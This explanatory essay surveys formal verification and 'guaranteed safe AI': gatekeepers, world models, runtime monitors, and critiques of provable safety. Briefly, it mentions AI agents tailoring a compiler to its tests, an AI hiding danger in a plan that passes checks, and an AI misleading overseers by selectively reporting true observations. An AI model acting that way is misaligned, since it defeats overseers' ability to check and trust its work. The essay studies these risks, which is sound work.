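| World model | Describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world | No model | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | No specification | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Shows how far the system meets the specification, given the world model | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

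One example is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the Rust program to behave like the C program and to be free of certain kinds of security flaws. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A self-driving car needs a much larger world model that covers other road users, the weather and the car's sensors.

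The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. The framework can also allow for errors in the world model. If a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then the system is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this lower limit is 99.9 per cent if the error rate is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if it is one in a thousand. The framework is therefore most sensitive to the accuracy of the world model, and some critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough.

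Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to make specifications easier to write. One is to require more than safety needs, for example that an AI system has no incentive to influence the outside world. This excludes some harmless systems but avoids having to define harm. The other is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anything, even though nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

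They expect AI to do much of the proving, and suggest training a system for this purpose on mathematics and computer science alone. It would interact only with a theorem prover, so it would learn little about the outside world and have no way to act on it.

### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, where he became director of a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In early 2024, the plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work, such as balancing an electricity grid, behind a "gatekeeper" that verified its outputs. ARIA hoped the demonstration would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

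In 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for developing the specialised AI that the plan required. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's money.

Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, as ARIA announced, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Her revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million into open-source tools with which AI agents can build models and proofs. The second reason she gives is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page invites teams to build security-critical software with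 machine-checked proofs, which a separate team then attacks.

If general-purpose AI is becoming good at proof without special funding, the technical half of the proposal looks more feasible than it did in 2023. The political half looks weaker, because neither gatekeepers nor proof-checking chips can stop a developer who does not use them. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is also working on ordinary software. With Lean's developers and the messaging service Signal, it aims to verify Signal's protocol and the code that implements it.

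### Proof for ordinary software

The case for proving ordinary software correct is mainly economic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that companies rarely use formal verification because, for most systems, the expected cost of bugs is lower than that of proofs. By 2009, proving seL4's 8,700 lines of C code correct had taken 20 person-years. Each line of code required about half a day of work and 23 lines of proof.

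Kleppmann expects AI to remove most of the effort of writing proofs. He argues that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The difficulty then moves to the specification, which still takes expertise but is much quicker to write than a proof. Early results support him on the effort of writing proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports that an AI agent solved 95 per cent of 423 programming specifications in Lean.

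In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives another reason for wanting proofs, which is that a capable AI system can tailor its code to any fixed set of tests. He cites a C compiler that AI agents built in two weeks, which contained values included only to satisfy its tests. A proof covers all inputs, so code cannot meet it by handling only selected ones. De Moura wants proofs checked by a small kernel that anyone can audit and compare with independent versions, and he does not want the company that supplies the AI to also supply the verifier.

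He also suggests a shortcut for writing specifications, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. For example, the specification for a fast search through a sorted list could be a program that reads the list from the beginning. AI would then write the fast version and prove that both programs always give the same answer.

De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. With little human guidance, a general-purpose AI system rewrote it in Lean, checked the new version against the library's existing tests, and proved that compressing and then decompressing data smaller than one gigabyte always returns the original. The AI chose this limit because it was enough to complete the proof. In a later version from Lean's developers, the caller can set the limit.

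This theorem would also be true of two programs that only copied their input, so other tests or theorems have to show that the compressor makes anything smaller. The same caution applies to de Moura's hope that verified components will fit together without the errors that now appear where they meet. If each component meets a shared specification, the combination has the properties that follow from that specification. But if the specification does not limit how long a component may take to reply, the combined system can still fail because one part is too slow.

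### What the provable class leaves out

People may be unable to prove the safety of the programs they most want, general AI systems that learn. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system that must prove each action safe before taking it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a general AI safe in advance, except for an imaginary design that needs an infeasible amount of computation. Yampolskiy suspects the same, though these views are expert judgements rather than theorems.

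A safe program that a verifier rejects can still be used if it runs inside a monitor that blocks every forbidden action before it happens. A single proof about the monitor covers every program inside it, and programs that were already safe behave as before. The filter of Melo and colleagues works this way. In *Return of the Theorem*, Meijer (2026) wants to treat AI agents similarly, as guilty until proven innocent, and to permit an action only after a formal check has shown it to be safe.

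This answer covers only harms that a monitor can detect in time. A monitor can block the deletion of a file, but it may not be able to predict that a piece of advice will hurt someone a year later. It also cannot always enforce a rule like Pérez-Acle's confidentiality requirement, because a breach shows up only when someone compares two runs of the program.

Tegmark and Omohundro's more radical answer, which they call controversial, is that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. Networks are good at learning because training can improve them through many small adjustments. But once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well, and code is easier to verify. The network might write the code itself, much as physicists turn their understanding of motion into equations, or other AI tools might extract it from the network's internal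 workings.

They worry that a network may need human-level general intelligence before it can put most of its knowledge into code, and that this might be too late. Tegmark has since conjectured, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, that more intelligent networks can extract a larger share of their own knowledge. If he is wrong, this route would leave out many of the abilities that make neural networks useful.

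Under Ammann's plan, engineers keep the network and look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that shrinks as the system runs. Suppose a controller halves the error in a room's temperature every minute. The square of the error is then a Lyapunov function. It falls to a quarter of its value each minute, so engineers can prove without simulation that the error approaches zero from any starting temperature. For complicated systems, they can train a second network to serve as the certificate and then verify that it has the required properties. That check can still take a lot of computation for large networks.

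Systems that change themselves need a new proof for each new version. If nobody finds one, the old version can keep running. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system would have to pause after every change while the verifier checked it. This delay is a disadvantage, since a competitor that skipped the proofs could improve its systems faster, and it gives Tegmark and Omohundro another reason to want the proof requirement built into the hardware.

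## The view that proofs describe models and not the world

A proof that a heating controller brings a room to the right temperature assumes that the room behaves as the equations describe. If someone leaves a window open in January, the room stays cold even though the proof is valid. Supporters of the third view think that such gaps limit formal verification far more than unprovable statements or undecidable questions do. They accept that engineers can build systems in ways that make proof possible, but they argue that serious failures mostly begin in parts of the world that nobody included in the mathematics, where a better prover would not help.

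### A false alarm caused by the moon

Brian Cantwell Smith set out the argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a talk on accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the report doubted it, partly because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York at the time. The station had detected radar signals reflected by the rising moon.

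Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith argues that a proof would probably not have exposed the problem. Designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the world, and write both the program and the specification in terms of it. If the model includes missiles but not the moon, the program can satisfy the specification and still raise the alarm at moonrise.

A proof of correctness therefore concerns how the program relates to the model. Logicians have a precise theory of that relationship, but Smith knew of no theory of how a model relates to the world. He wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. Simulations have the same weakness, because programmers build them from the same kind of model.

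Some gaps in a specification become obvious as soon as someone runs the program. Smith imagines a program that takes a number C and must find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1, it may return −1 and −14.

Other gaps are harder to close. Smith gives the example of a contract that requires a refrigerator to stay between 3 and 6 degrees inside, use no more than 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. This contract allows a cold plastic bag, or a refrigerator that flings projectiles when the door opens. It also rules out good refrigerators, since they would break the temperature clause if a customer ran a toaster inside. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which a verifier does not have.

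The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has reached a similar conclusion from studying accidents. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

Smith's argument shows that a proof cannot establish that its own model is adequate, but not that every model is inadequate. He points out that some subjects are much easier to model than others. Warehouse stocks and the flight paths of approaching aircraft are fairly regular, while negotiations are not. A telephone company can model its connections but not what people say to each other.

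### Programs as causes of physical events

In *Program Verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) went further, arguing that verification could not be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, even in theory. He reasoned that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer causes physical events, and no theorem can guarantee what a physical object will do. On this account, the proof of Max holds for anything that obeys the axioms for comparison and assignment, but only experience can show whether a particular chip obeys them.

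Ten researchers, including Leveson, protested to the journal in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They objected that Fetzer had attacked a goal nobody held, since the field had never promised an absolute guarantee of what hardware would do. Fetzer replied that Hoare held that position, having written in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless; his complaint was that people pursued it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance. The two sides seem to have disagreed less about what a proof shows than about what verification researchers had claimed for it.

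Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answers that Fetzer's reasoning would count equally against all applied mathematics. Newton's laws describe idealised bodies, yet they were accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The developers of seL4 still test their verified kernel, for example to measure its speed and to confirm that its interface is the one they intended. But testing has limits too, and Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, which no test drive would reveal.

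The gap that worried Fetzer is fairly narrow in practice. Manufacturers design chips to behave like the abstract machine in the proof, and every second of normal use provides billions of checks on whether they do. Smith's version of the argument is more serious for AI systems, because people want to use them to deal with things that nobody designed to match a program's model, such as the moon, the weather and the human body.

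### Mars landers and DNA synthesisers

In 2024 Andrew Dickson used this argument against the proposals of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. He supports verifying software but doubts that proofs will protect people from major AI threats in the near future, because the harm would happen in a physical world that nobody can model well enough.

Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to check the design of an onboard navigation system for bugs, and the tool covered every permitted input. The guarantee did not extend to the descent itself, or even to a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would raise the success rate from about 50 to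 about 60 per cent, a large gain that would still leave about 40 per cent of missions failing.

The second example is the DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA to a customer's sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro would run one only with a proof of safety. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects over several years on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of simulated time in a single cell, chosen for its simplicity.

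Even a perfect model would need data about the body at the start of the simulation. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map one cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of a whole brain, and the map still contained errors that people had to correct by hand.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, agrees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that the synthesiser proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also objects to world models in general, because someone still has to show that the model a proof relies on matches reality. He would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

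Dickson expects AI to help much more with finding proofs than with building models. Experts have already spent millions of hours on the models, and he reasons that an AI system as good as a human expert would only add more hours of the same work. Significant help might therefore come only from superintelligence, which would be too late. AI's progress at writing proofs since 2024 fits his prediction about proofs. His prediction about models is less convincing, since many artificial experts could do decades of modelling work much faster, though they would still have to wait for laboratories to take the measurements.

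An adversary makes the problem worse. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is not enough when a person or an AI system is actively looking for inputs that nobody tested. But the same adversary can also look for places where the world model is wrong. A proof rules out only attacks that the model can represent, and a system more capable than the people who built the model may well find others.

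### How much is proved about defining harm

Suppose the model is perfect. The specification still has to define what counts as harm, and Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims that no specification can do this completely. Young uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful, and let I be what the specification implies about it. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the truth is before anyone consults the specification. If half of all actions are harmful, it is 1 bit. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. According to Young's theorem, if H(O) is greater than zero, then

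I(O;I) < H(O),

so some uncertainty about harm always remains.

The paper is a three-page outline that gives no full proof, and the condition it states is not enough. In information theory, I(O;I) is never larger than H(O), but the two are equal whenever the specification gives the right answer in every case, however uncertain the truth was beforehand.

Young bases the strict inequality on the data processing inequality and on harm being "external" to the AI system. The data processing inequality is a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. So if people derive a specification from examples that leave some cases unclear, the specification must leave some uncertainty too. The dispute is over whether examples and rules must always leave some cases unclear. Young draws support for the premise that they must from philosophers such as Quine and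 Putnam, not from mathematics. The premise is plausible, given how long people have argued about harm in medicine, but nobody has proved it.

An incomplete specification can also be perfectly safe. Suppose half of all actions are harmful, and compare two specifications:

| | Harmful actions permitted | Harmless actions forbidden | I(O;I) / H(O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate specification | 5% | 5% | 0.71 |
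| Cautious specification | 0% | 20% | 0.61 |

Young proposes the ratio in the last column as a measure of how well a system is aligned. The cautious specification scores lower, yet it is the only one that allows no harm. Safety depends on the kind of error a specification makes, just as it does with a verifier.

Young's remedy is to limit what a machine can physically do. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the software does. Hardware could similarly limit a robot's speed, force and reach without anyone having to define harm.

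### Narrow properties and cautious models

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI answer Dickson in a similar way. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences and refuse any that match. Proving that the software does this requires no biology. The proof assumes that the machine makes the sequence it is told to make, which engineers can test by reading the DNA it produces. However, the machine would accept an order for a dangerous new virus that was not on the list, which is the kind of virus Dickson was worried about.

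Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that every guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody knows the exact temperature. She wants sound overapproximations, which are models that include everything the real system might do, along with much that it would never do. If no behaviour in such a model causes harm, no behaviour of the real system does either.

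For viruses, Ammann suggests looking at how they enter human cells. Researchers would model every pairing of a protein that the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This would avoid having to simulate a body. If no pair could let the virus in, it could not infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback Ammann accepts. She admits that it is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only one kind of harm, since many bacteria make people ill by releasing toxins.

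Dickson describes the proposal's supporters as wanting a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replies that the framework also allows for probabilities of harm. This correction is fair, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because a proof that the risk is below 1 per cent depends on the world model just as much as a proof that it is zero.

The same is true of overapproximation. Whether a model includes everything the world might do is an empirical question, and the designers at Thule would presumably have said theirs did. Cautious modelling makes the assumption easier to satisfy, because a wide range is more likely to contain the truth than a single value, but it cannot help with a cause nobody thought of.

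Dickson asks how a customer could know that the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes. Ammann would attach the proof to the machine with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, though she notes that people would then have to trust that hardware. She also considers an AI system that hides something dangerous in a plan that passes every check. If engineers can prove that only one plan meets the specification, the system can only supply or withhold that plan, so it cannot use its choice of plan to hide anything. Few practical tasks have a single solution, so she suggests a weaker version that limits how much choice the system has.

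She thinks the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is solid, but is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. Smith draws a similar distinction between regular and irregular subjects. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates limit the approach to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible, but cite a need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He says the approach is vaporware until someone builds a convincing demonstration.

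### A drone that stays within its area

A drone falls somewhere between a sorting program and a human body. Suppose an AI system flies one over a farm, and the specification is that the drone stays within a marked area. A small verified controller measures the distance to the boundary and overrides the AI by braking when the drone gets too close. The proof needs only a few worst-case figures:

- The drone never moves faster than V = 10 metres per second over the ground.
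- Full braking begins at most t = 0.5 seconds after the drone reaches the trigger distance.
- The motors can slow the drone by at least 4 metres per second every second, and the wind cancels at most 1 of these, which leaves b = 3.
- The measured distance to the boundary is wrong by at most e = 3 metres.

Before the brakes take effect, the drone travels at most V × t = 5 metres. While braking, it travels at most V² / 2b, or about 16.7 metres, for a total of just under 22 metres. If the controller brakes whenever the measured distance is 25 metres or less, the true distance at the trigger point is at least 22 metres, so the drone stops inside the area.

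This short proof covers every route the AI might choose and every pattern of wind within the limit. It also answers part of Dickson's objection about initial data, because nobody has to know the exact wind or the drone's exact position. But it is a theorem about four inequalities. To apply it to the drone, engineers need evidence for each inequality and for some assumptions that are not stated in the calculation.

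| Assumption | What could make it false | Can the drone monitor it in flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Position is accurate to 3 metres | Someone jams or fakes the satellite signal | Partly, by comparing independent sensors |
| Speed stays below 10 metres per second | A strong tailwind | Yes, if the speed sensor works |
| Wind cancels at most 1 unit of braking | A sudden gust | Partly; it can estimate the present wind but not the next gust |
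| Motors supply 4 units of braking | Ice, a weak battery or a damaged propeller | Partly; a fault may appear only under full braking |
| Braking starts within 0.5 seconds | An overloaded processor | Yes, with a separate timer |
| The stored boundary is the real one | Someone entered the wrong coordinates | No; people have to check it before the flight |
| The code runs as the proof describes | A compiler error or hardware fault | Partly, by comparing two processors |

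Ammann recommends a runtime monitor, which compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup controller if they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but remarks that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. The drone example suggests that monitoring can be useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor can check some of the conditions while there may still be time to act.

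In one design that Ammann describes, the backup also removes the need to prove that the AI flies safely. Engineers only have to verify, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still recover from wherever the AI takes the drone. The braking controller above works in much the same way.

But detecting a false assumption does not always prevent a failure. Suppose a gust cancels 3 units of braking instead of 1, just as the drone reaches the trigger point. Stopping then takes 55 metres, and the boundary may be only 22 metres away. The drone would leave the area even if the monitor detected the gust immediately. Engineers can reduce this risk by widening the margin, or by having the drone land when the wind starts to rise, but they have to choose those limits from weather records and flight tests.

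A drone flying low could also cut its motors and drop, and its fall would depend more on gravity than on the wind. It would land inside the boundary and so satisfy the specification, even if it hit a farm worker.

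## The view that the cost of computation is the real barrier

The drone's proof is short because a few worst-case figures cover everything it needs. Most software can't be summarized this way. People who hold this view accept that a computer could usually answer questions about real systems in principle, since real machines have finite memory. They argue that finding the answers often takes more computing time or human effort than anyone can supply.

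### Proofs that nobody would read

An early version of the argument was about readers, not computers. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification would fail because nobody would read the proofs. They argued that mathematicians do not trust a theorem just because someone has written down a proof. The author explains it to colleagues, referees examine it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process is slow and imperfect. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for 11 years before Heawood found the flaw. When American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results, neither group could find a mistake in the other's calculations until a third group's proof supported the Americans.

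Program proofs would get no such attention. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification of simple substitutions that no one would sketch for a friend. They also saw no reason to think a proof would still hold after a one-line change to the program.

Machine checking lets people rely on a proof without reading it. They still have to read the specification and trust the kernel, but everyone who uses a proof assistant shares its kernel, so many people have a reason to examine it. De Millo and colleagues considered automatic verifiers, but thought that trusting one would take blind faith and that formal proofs would be too long for one to work anyway. They cited Albert Meyer's calculation that a computer able to decide every statement of up to a thousand bits in one simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even with components the size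 of protons. That calculation applies to deciding every statement, whereas a kernel only has to check proofs that someone has already found.

Mathematicians have recently sometimes had confidence in a proof before any reader understood it. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version in Lean. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Moshkovitz, who is married to Scott Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks working out the argument with colleagues. At first almost nobody understood the proof, but the Lean version already gave experts good reason to believe it.

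In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) has mixed feelings about the 1979 paper but still holds that a good proof should explain why something is true and help people prove other things. These qualities matter a great deal in mathematics but less in a proof about a payroll system, whose users mainly want it to pay the right amount.

Lipton also still asks who proves that the specification is correct, and machine checking does not resolve this. The French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates, and someone writing a specification for it would have to state them all correctly. Someone also has to repair the proof when the rates change, although AI is now reducing that work.

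### Why a bug is easier to demonstrate than its absence

The programmer Ron Pressler, who blogs as pron, makes a more mathematical case in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, based on a 2016 talk. He draws on complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the amount of computation needed to solve them grows with their size.

| Class | What it contains | A verification question in the class |
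|---|---|---|
| P | Questions that a computer can answer in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size | Is this text a valid proof? |
| NP | Questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly | Can some input make this loop-free program fail? |
| coNP | Questions for which every "no" has such evidence | Is this loop-free program safe on every input? |
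| PSPACE | Questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size | Can this program, with loops and n bits of memory, ever reach a forbidden state? |

A failing input is short evidence of a bug, but there may be no comparably short evidence that a program has no failing input. Pressler cites a 1979 theorem by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow about formulas built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". They proved that some proof system has a short proof of every such formula that is always true if and only if NP and coNP are the same class. Most experts think the classes differ. If so, then in any given proof system some safe programs have only enormously long proofs, and a fast checker is little help with those.

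For PSPACE, Pressler gives a tiny program that has only true-or-false variables and function calls, with no loops or recursion. The first function tries both values of a and requires success with both. The next tries both values of b and requires success with at least one. The functions continue to alternate in this way up to f, and the last one tests the formula

((a and b) or c) and not d and (e or f).

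This amounts to a game in which one player chooses a, c and e to make the formula false, and the other chooses b, d and f to make it true. The first player wins by making a and c false. Six variables have only 64 combinations of values, but deciding who wins such a game is in general as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and with a few hundred variables every known method takes infeasibly long on some games.

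Pressler argues that restricting the programming language does not avoid the problem. Anyone can guarantee that a program halts by adding a counter that stops each loop after 2^100 passes. No real run would reach the limit, so the program is no easier to verify. Dividing a program into modules does not help in general either. He cites a 2005 result by Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen showing that there is probably no general way to avoid the computation needed to examine the combinations of interacting components, even when there are only a few components.

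### How much of the hardness is proved

Much of this hardness depends on unproved conjectures. If P equalled NP, computers could find failing inputs, and proofs of reasonable length, in time that grew as a fixed power of the problem's size. Whether P equals NP was still unknown in late November 2026, when Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reported speculation that AI might settle the question. As Axios points out, even a proof that they are equal might not provide a method fast enough to use.

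AI has settled some related questions. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerned satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes a true-or-false formula true. The hypothesis implied that the time needed to solve SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Aaronson gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log(n)). For a million variables, √log(n) is about 3.7, so the number of steps still has more than 100,000 digits. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026) that there would be no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field.

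In November, models from the same companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations with polynomials. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle whether P ≠ NP, but reports that Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof might not be far away.

Some verification problems provably take exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP. One is deciding whether a program can reach a given line when its variables are all true-or-false and its procedures can call themselves. *Analysis of Boolean Programs* (Godefroid and Yannakakis, 2016) gives algorithms for several questions about such programs and proves that they are optimal in the worst case. It also identifies classes of programs that are easier to analyse, which may be more useful to an engineer who can choose how to write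 the program.

### One invariant for 2^100 paths

Symons and Horner's 1,000-line program, with its hundred two-way branches, has about 10^30 paths. Systems with several components have a similar problem, known as state explosion. Ten components with ten states each have 10^10 joint states, which a computer could check in ten seconds at a billion states a second. Twenty such components have 10^20 joint states, which would take the same computer about 3,000 years.

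But a proof does not have to visit the paths or states one by one. Suppose the 1,000-line program adjusts a valve whose level starts at 50, and each of its hundred branches looks like this, with a different condition each time:

```
if open { level := min(level + 5, 100); }
else    { level := max(level - 3, 0); }
```

The specification requires the level to end between 0 and 100. The level starts in that range. If it is in range before a branch, it is still in range afterwards, because one side of the branch cannot raise it above 100 and the other cannot lower it below 0. Being in range is therefore an inductive invariant, the general form of Hoare's loop invariant. Two small checks for each branch cover all 2^100 paths. Doubling the length of the program squares the number of paths but only doubles the number of checks.

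Invariants can cover joint states too. For example, radio stations in a ring might pass around a token, with each station transmitting only while it holds the token. The specification is that no two stations transmit at once. The invariant is that exactly one station holds the token, which is true at the start and stays true whenever a station passes the token on. The specification therefore holds however many stations there are.

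So the huge counts rule out exhaustive testing, which is what Symons and Horner use them for, but they do not rule out proof. The hard part of a proof is finding the invariant. For the radio stations, the specification would not work as one. If two stations held tokens and neither was transmitting, the specification would be true, but it could become false a moment later. This situation never arises, but proving that takes the stronger statement about the token. In a large program, finding statements like that can be most of the work.

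Tools can prove some properties of a program by ignoring detail. Pressler describes a program that repeatedly halves a number if it is even and adds 1 if it is odd. The number can take infinitely many values, but a tool that tracks only whether it is odd or even has four states to examine. This is enough to prove that the program only ever halves even numbers. But halving an even number can give an odd or an even result, so if asked whether the result is even, the tool would have to return "don't know".

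McMillan says in *Coming to Grips with Complexity in Computer-Aided Verification* that progress in identifying which details are relevant did more than anything else to make model checking usable on real chip designs.

### Large easy formulas and small hard ones

SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, yet engineers solve it routinely. They translate a question about a circuit or a program into a formula and give it to a SAT solver, which can handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. The solver guesses values for the variables, and when the guesses lead to a contradiction, it identifies which ones caused it and adds a rule against that combination. If only three variables were responsible, the new rule eliminates an eighth of all possible assignments. Formulas from real circuits seem to have many contradictions that involve only a few variables, though nobody has a complete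 theory of why solvers do so well on them.

Much smaller formulas can be too hard for the same solvers. One states that 21 pigeons sit in 20 holes with no two sharing a hole. It needs only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and it is plainly false because there are more pigeons than holes. But standard solvers in effect build proofs by resolution, a rule that combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to give "B or C". In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof for a pigeonhole formula grows exponentially with the number of holes. Proof systems that allow counting arguments have short proofs of the same fact, so the difficulty comes from the method as much as from the problem.

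Worst-case results predict little about a particular verification task. If P and NP differ, every method has hard cases, but engineers still have to try a method to learn whether their task is hard for it.

The worst case matters more when somebody is trying to produce it. An attacker could write a program that does harm only when a cryptographic function of its input equals a certain value. The function is designed so that nobody can feasibly find such an input, and a verifier would be very unlikely to prove that none exists. A sound verifier would reject the program, but someone who only tested it would almost certainly miss the problem.

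### Evidence weaker than proof

De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability instead of perfection, as engineers do with bridges. They recommended reusing general-purpose code, because more people examine it and each successful use adds to the evidence that it works.

Pressler wants researchers to study the programs people actually write and the mistakes they make. His best example is a 2014 University of Toronto study of large distributed systems. It found that 92 per cent of catastrophic failures came from mishandling errors that the software had already reported. In 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures, simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the underlying fault. The researchers then wrote a small tool that looks for dangerous error handling and would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in four widely used systems. In a comment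 on Lipton's post, Pressler says that most research on formal methods has moved in this direction, towards finding more bugs with less effort.

Random testing can put a limit on a program's likely failure rate, however many paths the program has. If a program passes N tests, with inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, then its failure rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. A million successful tests therefore support a failure rate below three in a million, which is low enough for many purposes. But to support a rate below one failure in a billion hours, a single machine would have to run without failing for about 340,000 years.

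Symons and Horner object that software errors may not follow any distribution that standard statistics can handle. Random sampling largely avoids this problem, because the randomness comes from the choice of tests and not from the program. Their objection is much stronger if conditions change after testing or if an attacker chooses the inputs.

De Millo and colleagues also pointed to Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, which allows a tiny chance of error. Each round exposes a non-prime with a probability of at least three-quarters, so the chance of missing one after 50 rounds is below 1 in 10^30. A theorem guarantees this detection rate for every non-prime number. No such theorem exists for programs, and a bug may affect just one input in 2^64.

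The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is looking for heuristic explanations, which fall between testing and proof. They use the structure of a program or neural network to estimate how it behaves, without the certainty of a proof. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, starts from the assumption that quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose a program fails only when one subroutine detects a multiple of 1,000 and another detects a multiple of 2,000. If the two events are assumed to be unrelated, the estimate is that one input in two million causes a failure. But every multiple of 2,000 is also a multiple of 1,000, and taking this into account raises the estimate to one in 2,000.

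Such estimates are attractive for AI because they might reveal harmful behaviour too rare for testing to find, in networks too large for anyone to prove much about. Early results were mixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to predict how often small language models would produce particular unlikely words. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal values did better than random sampling, but worse than searching for inputs that produced those words.

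Heuristic explanations also give up one of the main advantages of proof, which is that a proof's validity does not depend on who found it. A true observation can make a heuristic estimate less accurate if someone leaves out another observation that would have corrected the error. An AI system could therefore mislead its overseers about its safety by reporting true observations selectively.

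## Do practical verification tasks run into unprovable or undecidable statements?

If the unprovable statements that Gödel's theorem describes matter in practice, some engineers should have correct programs that can't be proved correct in the logic they use. Ordinary software offers almost no examples of such programs. If the undecidability that Turing's theorem describes matters, verification tools should often fail to give an answer even when a proof exists, and tools do fail to give answers every day.

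### Where incompleteness enters a program proof

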